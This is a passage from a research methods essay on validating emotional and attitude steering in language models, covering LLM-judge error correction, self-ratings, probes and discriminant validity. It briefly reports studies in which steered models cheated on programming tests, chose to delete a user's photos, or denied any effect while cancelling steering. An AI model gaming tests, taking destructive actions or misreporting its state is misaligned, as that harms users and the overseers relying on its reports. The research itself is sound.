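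The 79% depends on how often the prompts worked, so other researchers should not expect the same figure. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) used a judge to decide whether steering a particular feature inside a model changed a personality trait as intended. The judge accepted 286 of 723 candidates. Three psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the judge had accepted. The judge's recall was therefore 75% and its false-positive rate 31%, roughly similar to those of the judge in Geng and colleagues' study. But only 36% of the candidates it accepted were valid, because only 19% of all candidates were valid. If a contempt instruction mostly fails, most of the responses that a similar judge labels contemptuous will be mislabeled.

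The choice of raters also matters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathy. Agreement was typically poor (a median weighted kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 aspects. Ordinary readers are still the right raters if "contempt" means what an ordinary user would recognise as contempt, but the team needs to state that definition.

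Raters also need a task that matches the rule. In *The Severance Problem*, two people saw pairs of responses and picked the one that showed a trait more strongly, and they agreed with the judge's scores in 194 of 200 choices. This is good evidence that the judge can rank responses, but a judge that scored everything 20 points too high would agree with them just as often. To test a cutoff, raters have to decide whether each response shows the attitude.

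### Correcting the pass rate

A team that knows how often its judge errs can estimate how many responses really express the attitude. If $\theta$ is the true share, the observed pass rate $p$ combines the genuine expressions that the judge passes with the other responses that it passes by mistake:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\theta)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives

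$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the form used here and states its assumption that recall exceeds the false-positive rate, meaning that the judge does better than guessing.

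Suppose the judge in the invented study has the error rates from Geng and colleagues and passes 65 of the 100 contempt responses. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.65 - 0.37}{0.82 - 0.37} = \frac{0.28}{0.45} \approx 0.62$$

The judge wrongly passes about 14 responses and wrongly fails about 11, so the errors nearly cancel and the correction is small. At other pass rates they do not cancel. With the same judge, an observed pass rate of 40% would imply that only 7% of the responses were contemptuous, and an observed 80% would imply 96%. Even if all 100 responses were contemptuous, this judge would pass only 82 on average, so the team's requirement of 80 passes is far stricter than it probably intended.

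The corrected figure is also very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance that combines the uncertainty in the pass rate with the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{recall}(1-\text{recall})}{m_1}}{(\text{recall}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses the judge scored, $m_1$ is the number of human-labelled responses that express the attitude, and $m_0$ is the number that do not. With $n = 100$, $m_1 = 62$ and $m_0 = 38$, the 95% interval is about 28 percentage points either side of 62%. Scoring more responses would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited responses and the same 100 human labels, it would still be about 18 points either side.

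For a study this small, it makes sense to have people read all 200 responses and use the judge as a second opinion. Correcting for the judge's errors is more useful when there are thousands of responses or the judge is much better. If the judge had 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the same 100 scored responses and 100 labels would give an interval of about plus or minus 12 points.

The correction assumes that the judge's measured error rates also apply to the responses being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper raised similar points. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm that the rates held for such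 pairs.

The assumption can fail badly. James Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in those rates. The judge in Geng and colleagues' study has a J of about 0.45. On biology questions, one judge that Fiedler tested had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct the comparison between two models, the corrected result in one subject favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

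In the invented study, the judge's error rates are as likely to differ between the two poles as between two models. A judge might label only clear cases as contempt but count any polite sentence as respect. Suppose its recall for respect is 95%, its false-positive rate is 60%, and it passes 88% of the respect responses. Correcting the 88% with these rates implies that 80% are truly respectful. Correcting it with the judge's rates for contempt would give 113%, which is impossible. The team therefore needs human labels from each pole, and from its own scenarios, before it corrects the judge's pass rates.

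Researchers disagree about which correction to use. The main alternative, PPI++, starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new and the labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods and, by Fiedler's account, found PPI++ more precise. Lee and colleagues object that such methods are biased when the new responses differ from the labelled ones. Suppose people saw contempt in 62% of a labelled sample, and the judge passed 65% of that sample and 70% of 1,000 new responses. With a typical adjustment, PPI++ gives about 64%, while the older correction gives 73%. If the new responses came from the same prompts and scenarios, the five-point difference in the judge's pass rates could easily be chance, and 64% is the better estimate. If the team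 had strengthened the instruction before collecting the new responses, the difference might be real, and PPI++ would understate it.

### What the remaining errors do to the direction

Correcting the pass rate does not identify which responses the judge wrongly passed, so they stay in the kept set and their activations go into the average. How much they distort the average depends on what they have in common.

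Take the composition that Geng and colleagues found (79% correct, 15% ambiguous, 6% reversed) and suppose it holds at both poles. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to content, so that a misjudged response is otherwise typical of its kind. With $\mu$ as before, the averages for the two kept sets are

$$\bar a_{\text{contempt}} = 0.79\,\mu_{\text{contempt}} + 0.15\,\mu_{\text{ambiguous}} + 0.06\,\mu_{\text{respect}}$$

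$$\bar a_{\text{respect}} = 0.79\,\mu_{\text{respect}} + 0.15\,\mu_{\text{ambiguous}} + 0.06\,\mu_{\text{contempt}}$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the ambiguous responses and leaves

$$v = (0.79 - 0.06)\,(\mu_{\text{contempt}} - \mu_{\text{respect}}) = 0.73\,(\mu_{\text{contempt}} - \mu_{\text{respect}})$$

The vector points in exactly the right direction but has only 73% of its full length. A probe would still rank texts in the same order, but for steering, the team would need a multiplier about 1.4 times as large to get the same effect.

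The errors need not be the same at both poles, however. If every kept respect response is correct while the contempt set is still 79/15/6, the result is

$$v = 0.79\,(\mu_{\text{contempt}} - \mu_{\text{respect}}) + 0.15\,(\mu_{\text{ambiguous}} - \mu_{\text{respect}})$$

If ambiguous responses lie on the line between contempt and respect, the second term only makes the vector longer. If they differ in some other way, such as by being evasive, the vector's direction will partly reflect evasiveness. The second case seems more realistic for contempt, since chat models produce respectful responses more easily than contemptuous ones.

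Judging errors that depend on a response's content can bias the direction even when the two poles have equal error rates. For example, a judge might mistake brevity for contempt and enthusiasm for respect. The ambiguous responses kept as contemptuous would then be terse and those kept as respectful would be effusive, and that difference would remain in the direction. Judges do rely on such surface features. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of each model's verbosity correlated with its word counts at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

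Genuine expressions that the judge wrongly rejects can cause the same problem. If the judge recognises insults but misses cool dismissiveness, the direction would represent insult better than contempt in general, even if every response in the kept set were contemptuous. The team can look for such patterns by comparing the length, scenario and tone of the judge's false positives and misses with those of its correct decisions. But the sample of 100 would contain about 14 false positives and 11 misses, so only a strong pattern would be visible.

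### Rescoring with a second judge

The team can detect errors peculiar to one judge by having another model score the same responses with the same prompt. Shin and colleagues did this for all 324 of their conversations, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second judge. They had a particular reason to check, because their first judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models under test.

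The two judges ranked the conversations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also closely agreed on the main result, that models endorsed users' plans more strongly when users expressed distress. The increase was 12.9 points on the first judge's scores and 13.9 on the second's, though the second judge's scores were about ten points higher throughout. Two of the researchers also scored 72 conversations without knowing the condition or the model. Their scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.70 and were about 24 points higher.

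That level difference can greatly affect which responses pass a fixed cutoff, though it does not matter when comparing conditions. With a cutoff of 70, a response that scores 64 with one judge and 74 with another fails with the first and passes with the second. The team should therefore report how many items change between pass and fail, along with the rank correlation, and repeat the main analysis with the second set of scores. To apply the same standard with both judges, it has to set each one's cutoff from human labels.

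The second judge should come from a different company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, measured how often judges made mistakes on the same items. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Even 0.34 is high enough to limit what extra judges can add. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

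$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found about 2.2 votes in a panel of nine judges from seven families that classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

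Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their scores are correct. If two judges both score bluntness as contempt, they will agree, and only human raters can catch the error. Once there are two judges, adding human labels is probably more useful than adding more judges.

### Judging tone and measuring behaviour

The team could measure what the model does instead of how its responses sound. For example, they could count the usable comments it gives the short-story writer, test whether its spreadsheet repair works, or record which of two users it chooses to help first. Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and recorded which it preferred. Adding a direction for a positive emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

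A model's behaviour can change without its tone showing it. In another experiment, the same researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Adding the direction for "desperate" made cheating more common, but in some cases the text remained composed and methodical. Subtracting the direction for "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. A judge scoring only tone would have detected the effect of subtracting "calm" but missed some of the effect of adding "desperate".

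*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers another interpretation of the composed cheating. It argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, strengthening the desperation should have produced visibly desperate text, and that the direction may represent the kind of situation the model is in. The behaviour cannot settle the matter because cheating is compatible with desperation, indifference to the rules, or a correct judgment that the task has no honest solution.

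The same behaviour can often come from different attitudes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measured how often models trained toward negative or positive beliefs about themselves stopped after being told they were wrong. Models with a negative belief about their competence stopped 9 to 14 percentage points more often than those with a positive one. But in four of the five training runs, a negative belief about their worth had nearly as large an effect, 11 to 12.5 points. Someone who saw only the stopping could not have told which belief the training had instilled. Effects on behaviour can also be small. In a negotiation, negative beliefs about worth reduced the share that models claimed by less than two points.

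Unhelpfulness is an unreliable sign of contempt. A model may give a poor answer because the question is hard, and a contemptuous expert may still give an excellent one. Requiring an unhelpful answer as well as a scornful tone would therefore exclude valid examples of contempt.

Measures that count words or phrases in the text also need human validation. Contreras counted refusal phrases as an objective measure of how guarded models were. People tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as *less* guarded (a correlation of −0.42), and Contreras did not interpret the measure.

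For the invented study, judged tone is the better basis for the pass rule, because the claim is about what the model writes and the activations come from the same text. Behaviour is the better check if the team wants to claim more, such as that contempt makes the model less willing to help. An attitude expressed in text need not carry over into later choices, as the gambling task of Ho and colleagues showed. Behaviour is also useful when the tone might be a performance, since a model playing Snape can sneer while still helping fully and carefully. A single choice is weak evidence about a single response, so the team should compare behaviour across whole conditions, including the neutral one, and use the tone score to decide whether each item passes.

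## Asking the model about its own attitude

Judges and human raters have to infer the attitude from the text. The team in the invented study could instead ask the model by following each response with the question "How contemptuous of me do you feel right now, from 0 to 9?" A self-rating like this takes almost no extra work, and it might reveal an attitude that doesn't show in the text. The review by Hauser and colleagues showed that psychologists mostly check their manipulations this way.

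A model asked to rate its own attitude can produce a number without drawing on any internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount self-reports. Models learn from human text full of first-person descriptions of feelings, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Prompts designed to cause anxiety raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, but a model could get those scores from learned associations between different aspects of anxiety.

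In the invented study, the model could take an even easier shortcut, because the instruction is still in the conversation when the model is asked to rate itself. A model that answered the user politely could write "9" just because it had read "Treat the user with contempt." Its self-rating would then have the same fault as a score from a judge that has seen the instruction.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a report counts as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, so a report does not qualify if the model inferred its state from something odd in its earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. Researchers can test for an internal influence by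 altering a model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. A team that elicits contempt with a prompt can't isolate that influence, because the model can read both the instruction and its own reply.

### What answering does to people

Asking people about their state can change it, even when they answer honestly. Hauser and colleagues point out that a check can undo, amplify or otherwise alter the effect of a manipulation. In one experiment, sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives in general, but not if they had first described their feelings. The researchers' explanation was that describing the sorrow led people to connect it with the experiment instead of with their lives as a whole.

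In another case, psychologists had found that people's judgments depend on how easily they can recall relevant examples. A later study, using several versions of the task, found this effect only when participants rated the ease of recall before making the judgment. This check may have been necessary because it supplied the conscious label "easy" or "difficult".

Researchers can protect the main result by asking at the end, but this weakens the check because people may have forgotten how they felt or may infer it from what they did. Someone who has just punished an opponent may conclude that they were angry, and a language model can draw the same kind of inference from its own transcript. Hauser and colleagues recommend running the experiment both with and without the check, moving the check to a pilot study, or using a measure that participants do not notice. A judge that scores finished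 responses is one such measure.

### Reading a model before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether rating questions affect language models in a similar way. They used eight open-weight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they generated 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. They chose 40 of the topics, such as a rejected job application, to bring out a particular state. The other 60 were everyday matters such as planning a move.

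The researchers studied four states, each with two poles: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). To build a probe for each state, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions with an instruction for each pole. They then subtracted one pole's mean activation from the other's and scaled the difference by the variance within the poles.

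At every turn, they asked the model "could you rate how happy you are right now", or the equivalent for another state, on a scale from 0 to 9. They took the expected value over the ten digits as the rating. They also read the probe at three points:

- *Before the question*, averaged over the model's latest response.
- *After the question*, at the token where the model's answer begins.
- *At the next turn*, at the token where the model's next response begins in the original conversation. There, an ordinary user message takes the place of the rating question.

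A weak link between ratings and probe scores could mean that the probes were bad, so Martorell and Bianchi validated them in two ways that did not involve ratings. First, they steered each model toward one pole and then the other, and a judge model picked the response that better expressed one of them, such as happiness. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the judge picked the intended response 63 to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. Second, they told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible", or in the saddest, and removed the instruction before reading the probe so that the probe could not detect its wording. The scores differed in the intended direction in all 32 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

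These tests are good evidence that the probes work, though some work better than others. In two combinations, both for impulsivity, stronger steering did not make the judge more accurate. The researchers had also tuned their instructions on only one of the eight models, and they used every response to build the probes without requiring any to pass a check first. The tests therefore don't show that each response expressed the intended state.

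### What the question changed

The table gives averages over the eight models. "Association" is how many standard deviations the rating changes for each one-standard-deviation rise in the probe score, after adjusting for drift over the conversation. "Shift" is the difference between the probe score after a question and the score at the next turn.

| State | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift after the question about the state | Shift after a question about response length |
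|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

Before the question, the probe score was almost unrelated to the rating. For wellbeing, interest and focus, ratings rose over the ten turns while these probe scores fell. In the 13 combinations with a significant positive association before the question, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating. After the question, 19 combinations had such an association, and the average was 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only significant results. Across all 32 combinations, the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

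A measure this weak would be almost useless for deciding which items pass. Shared variance of 2.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. If the same held for contempt and the team kept the half of its responses with the highest self-ratings, that half would average only about 0.11 standard deviations higher on the contempt probe than the full set. Even with 13.6% shared variance, the gain would be only about 0.3 standard deviations.

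The shifts in the table are in units of the ordinary variation in the probe score at the next turn:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar s_{\text{after question}} - \bar s_{\text{next turn}}}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{next turn}})}$$

The median absolute shift across the 32 combinations was 3.1 standard deviations. The question about the length of the last response, which doesn't mention feelings, also shifted the score by a median of 3.1. Questions about formality and about the user's state had similar effects.

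So the models were probably not reacting specifically to a question about feelings. One likely reason for the shift is that every question asked for a single digit, while at the next turn the model was about to write several sentences. In most combinations, the probe score at the start of a response partly predicted the score over the response that followed. The interest score may have fallen furthest because a model has little room to express interest in one digit. Whatever the cause, activations read after the question are a poor guide to the conversation before it. Probe scores at the start of consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but the score after the rating question correlated with the next turn's score at only 0.12.

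The stronger association after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to write, because the model computes the rating at the same token where the researchers read the probe. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this. They also found that a rating was associated with the probe only when they read the probe after the question asking for that rating. For example, the happiness rating was barely related to the wellbeing probe after the question about length.

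### Whether the ratings reflect the right state

The ratings respond to changes in the model's internals. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the matching rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change from one pole to the other was between 0.9 and 2.1 points, depending on the state. But some of this change may come from disturbing the model in general, rather than from the probe's particular direction. In the two smallest Llama models, the probe's direction moved the rating more than any of 20 random directions did in only four of eight cases.

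The timing of the steering also matters. In one model, Llama 3B, steering only up to the question changed the ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points. Steering from the question onward had nearly the full effect on these three. For focus, steering before the question produced 29% of the full effect. Asking how the model had felt "while writing your last response" helped little, raising the association with the earlier probe score by at most 0.05.

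The ratings also often did not mainly reflect the states they named. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 combinations, when matching ratings to probes at random would give about 8. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. The models' self-ratings were also related to their ratings of the user almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant", and for focus the relation to the user ratings was closer. In the invented study, a high self-rating for contempt might therefore reflect boredom, or an impression that the user is irritated.

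These results may not hold for the largest current models. Larger models' ratings did not follow the state before the question any better, but the largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters. The researchers also ran the models at reduced numerical precision, used one wording for each state and did not allow reasoning before the answer. Their conversations contained no instruction to adopt an attitude. A contempt prompt would produce much larger differences, and self-ratings would probably separate the contempt condition from the respect condition. However, the model could be basing its ratings on the instruction, and the separation would not show which of the 100 contempt responses had failed to show contempt.

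The probes may measure emotion expressed in the text better than they measure any state independent of it. This seriously limits their use for discovering what a model feels, but it matters much less for a manipulation check, because "attitude" here means something that shows in the writing.

### Injected pain that models do not report

A prompt stays in the conversation, so a model can use it when it rates itself. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, altered the activations directly instead of using a prompt. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three open-weight models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, while they did neutral tasks. The models then had to report whether anything had changed, choosing among pain, sadness,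 fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. In a control condition, they saw the same altered answers without the direction added to their activations, so they could rely only on the text.

The models almost never named pain. The 32-billion-parameter model never did in 2,880 trials. For the two smaller models, Ferrara compared reports on pain, sadness and fear with the control in 108 conditions. In 106 of them, the injected state never produced a correct report that the text alone had not produced, which puts the rate of such reports below 2.5%. Keeping the direction active during the question and answer made little difference. At about the strength used in the earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

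The information was present where the models formed their answers, since a probe there separated pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98 to 100%, compared with 58 to 77% when only the altered text was available. Small add-ons trained for the purpose also let the models report the injected state correctly on every held-out task. The direction also affected choices. When the 32-billion-parameter model could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80 to 83% of the time when steered toward pain and 16 to 29% when steered toward sadness.

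The injected state may be closer to self-reproach than to pain, so the models may have been right not to call it pain. Ferrara's manipulation check gives this some support. The 8-billion-parameter model continued ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", and a keyword search counted words of physical pain and words of negative self-evaluation, such as "guilty" and "worthless". No completion contained a word for physical pain. At the strength used in the earlier work, nine of the ten contained a self-critical word, and at a higher strength all ten did. But five of those nine and six of those ten were lists of options the model had written, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", which don't express guilt. Even if the state is self-reproach, that can't fully explain the reports, because the unmodified models mostly answered that nothing had changed at all.

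The invented study would have the same problem if the team counted insulting words. A polite response might list "pathetic" and "stupid" as words to avoid in a short story, and a keyword search would count both as contempt. Someone has to read the matches, and the team also has to count them in the neutral condition. In a similar check for joy, Ferrara found that the 7-billion-parameter model used joyful vocabulary in 90% of completions without any steering.

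Self-reports can also give false positives. At the highest strength, the 8-billion-parameter model named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgments of a neutral passage that it was told someone else had written. The direction was affecting everything the model wrote, so the self-reports were not good evidence of introspection. Because a contempt prompt could have the same effect, a team that collects self-ratings should also ask the model to rate a neutral passage.

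The reports were sometimes informative. In 6 of 20 conditions involving sadness or fear, the steered models named the emotion more often for themselves than for the neutral passage. Still, unsteered copies of the models usually did better when judging the answers as someone else's text. They labelled 15 to 79% of the answers written under strong pain steering as pain, depending on the model. When the models had the same kind of text in their own conversation and reported on themselves, they named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials. This supports using an outside judge, even if the judge is the same model in a fresh conversation.

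### Acting on a state without reporting it

Berg and Kaiser found in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) that a state a model does not report can still affect what it does later. Seven open-weight models wrote short passages about two "zones" with meaningless names. The researchers then had each model reread its text, steering it toward a positive or negative state during the passages about one zone. They switched off the steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so the steering could influence the choice only through the cache, which stores the model's computations on earlier text. In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone.

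In a further experiment, one of the models had a tool that cancelled the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions. In one transcript, the model wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and cancelled the steering in the same turn, so someone relying on that statement would have concluded that the steering had no effect.

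But the choices do not show that the model had an attitude of its own. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages as visits by a person named Maya, and in three models, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits. The steering seems mainly to have made a zone look good or bad to anyone who might choose it. Accurate self-reports would not show that the model had its own attitude either, because a model can give them even when its choices have shifted in unintended ways.

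### Asking in a copy of the conversation

Researchers can copy a conversation with a language model, which they can't do with a person, so they can ask for a rating without affecting later turns. In the invented study, the team would save the scenario, the instruction and the response, and record the activations over the response. It would then ask the rating question in a copy, or branch, note the number, discard the branch and continue the original conversation without the question. Martorell and Bianchi used this method for every rating question.

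Branching is most useful in conversations with several turns. These models process text from left to right, so a question added after a response can't change the activations already computed for that response. With a single response per item, the question won't affect the measurement as long as the team reads activations from the response and asks afterwards. But if the conversation continues, the question and the number become part of the model's input at every later turn. Ho and colleagues relied on this effect to induce emotion.

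Branches also let the team ask several questions at the same point without one affecting another. The team could ask how contemptuous the model feels, how contemptuous the user seems, and how long the last response was. If the contempt instruction raises all three ratings by similar amounts, the first is weak evidence of contempt toward the user.

The branch in which the model is asked about its attitude has to contain the whole conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that detailed questionnaires can predict a model's behaviour within the same session about as well as they predict people's, but that for most models this predictive power collapses when the questionnaire and the behaviour don't share a context. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more stable but did not restore their predictive power. Instructing a model to show contempt might likewise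 produce consistent self-ratings that don't predict its replies.

In a study that uses steering, the team would need to copy the cache or repeat the steering at the same tokens, because copying the text alone is not enough. When Berg and Kaiser had a model reread a transcript without the steering, the additional effect of the steered cache on the model's choice disappeared. If the attitude comes only from a prompt, rereading the full text, including the instruction, reproduces the original activations apart from small numerical differences.

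Branching protects the conversation but does not make the self-rating valid. The model still produces the number after reading the question, and the weak associations that Martorell and Bianchi found came from branches. Removing the instruction from the branch would prevent the model from copying its answer from the instruction, but the model would then be judging its own text. A judge from another company is better for that, with the response presented as someone else's.

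The team should therefore leave self-ratings out of the pass rule and report them, if at all, as a separate result. If the blind judge gives a response 85, the item passes even if the model rates its own contempt at 0, because the claim is about what the model wrote. A polite reply that the judge scores at 20 fails even if the model rates its contempt at 9, since the model may only be repeating the instruction.

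## Checking that the prompt changed only the intended attitude

A response can pass the check and still distort a contempt direction. In the invented study, the contempt instruction may also lead the model to write shorter and less formal answers, sound angry, and discuss the user's incompetence instead of the spreadsheet. A judge that scores only contempt gives such a response 85 and doesn't record these other changes. They still enter the direction, because subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the poles. A prompt is selective if it changes only the intended attitude, and the pass rule doesn't test for that.

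Loosely matched prompts make the problem worse. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists example prompts for building directions. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance, and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The results will differ in length, medium and reader as well as formality. The invented study avoids some of this because the model answers the same 100 messages at both poles, but answers to the same message can still differ in many ways.

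### Scoring the rival properties

The team can have the judge score each response for other properties as well as contempt. In psychology, a measure has discriminant validity if it does not pick up things it was not meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression test, which should not turn out to measure anxiety. Before the main run, the team should list the other properties that the prompt is likely to change. A program can count words, and the blind judge can score the rest, each in a separate call so that one score doesn't influence the next.

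The results might look like this for the responses that passed (all figures are invented):

| Property | Contempt mean | Respect mean | Standard deviation within a pole | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt (0–100) | 78 | 14 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Anger (0–100) | 41 | 6 | 14 | 2.5 |
| Formality (0–100) | 38 | 62 | 15 | −1.6 |
| Length in words | 90 | 170 | 50 | −1.6 |
| Sentences about the user, not the task (%) | 50 | 22 | 20 | 1.4 |
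| Coherence (0–100) | 92 | 94 | 8 | −0.25 |

The prompts changed contempt most, but they also changed other things, including anger. Anger is the most worrying of these because it is a different attitude. The model could be angry on the user's behalf, for example at the company that made the spreadsheet program, without any contempt for the user. The team can't tell from the table how much of the contempt direction is anger, because a large difference on the judge's scale may be a small one in the activations, or the reverse. The team could reword the instruction to ask for cool dismissiveness and pilot it again. It could also elicit anger without contempt, build a direction from that, and check how similar it is to the contempt direction.

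There is no standard cutoff for how large a difference in a rival property is acceptable, so the team has to choose its own limits in advance. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity* notes that methods that compare correlations also lack a standard cutoff.

The judge may also confuse the properties with one another. According to *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), changing only a model's expressive style changed its judged personality, even when the prompt specified no trait. The effect was large for conscientiousness and agreeableness and small for openness. A judge might therefore score a reply as angry just because it is blunt.

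In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The team would have both the judge and human raters score contempt and anger. The judge's contempt scores should correlate more strongly with the human raters' contempt scores than with the judge's anger scores. If the first correlation is 0.6 and the second is 0.8, the judge is probably measuring general hostility rather than contempt and anger separately.

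Response length needs different treatment. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that models given a persona systematically wrote longer responses and met far fewer of the constraints in their instructions. To see whether length explained this and the other effects, the researchers kept only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by no more than about 20%, and separately adjusted for length by regression. The persona multiplied the odds of meeting a constraint by 0.124 before adjusting for length and by 0.127 after.

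The researchers call length a mediator, meaning that the persona causes the extra length, which may then affect the outcome. Contempt probably works similarly, since a dismissive reply is often short because it is dismissive. If the team kept only pairs of equal length, it would lose the curt dismissals and keep the tirades, so the direction would represent a different kind of contempt. It is safer to build the main direction from all the passing responses and a second one from the length-matched pairs. If the two are nearly parallel, length matters little; otherwise, the team should report both.

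Researchers can avoid most of these differences by writing the texts themselves. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, and recorded activations as the model read them. This gives much tighter control than a prompt does. However, reading a trait in someone else's sentence may differ from expressing it in a reply.

### Telling the model to leave everything else alone

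The team could add a line to the contempt instruction such as "Do not change how formal you are." Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, using prompts that describe a person and ask the model to make choices as that person. In one case, the person either likes or avoids risk, and the model chooses between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. If the prompt says the person has no color preference, their attitude to risk should not affect the choice.

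The researchers measured how much it did affect the choice:

$$S = \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid T=+1),\ \pi(\cdot \mid T=-1)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the target attribute, such as high or low risk preference, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the two options. TV is the total variation distance, which for two options equals the change in the probability of either one. If the model picks tangerine 80% of the time as a risk-taker and 50% of the time as a cautious person, $S$ is 0.30. The researchers treated any value above 0.15 as a shift. A model that always picked pewter would have counted as neutral, because neutrality did not require an even split.

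One study compared prompts that stated a preference on an unrelated matter with prompts that stated there was none. The main test used five open-weight models and 477 held-out "worlds", each of which combined a question with rules under which the target attribute should make no difference. When the prompt stated a preference, the unrelated choice shifted in 0 to 3.6% of worlds, depending on the model. When the prompt stated that there was no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7 to 76.3% of worlds, and in 51 to 81% of cases on 160 newly written questions. How often the choice shifted also depended on the attributes. When the choice was between equally saturated red and blue, two of the five models hardly ever shifted.

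The models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked what preference the prompt had stated, so they had not overlooked the statement of neutrality. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choice. All 515 would have passed a manipulation check that tested only whether the model could report what the prompt said.

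Shifts like these can bias the effect a researcher wants to measure. In 60 investment decisions, five models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the person had no color preference and that the brochure colors were random. The researchers estimated the effect of risk preference as the difference between risk-takers and cautious people in the probability of choosing the volatile fund. Averaged over the five models, this difference was 0.950 when the volatile fund's brochure had a vivid color and the stable fund's a muted one, but 0.695 when the researchers swapped the colors. The irrelevant colors therefore changed the estimate by 25.5 percentage points. The change was large in three models and near zero or slightly negative in the other two.

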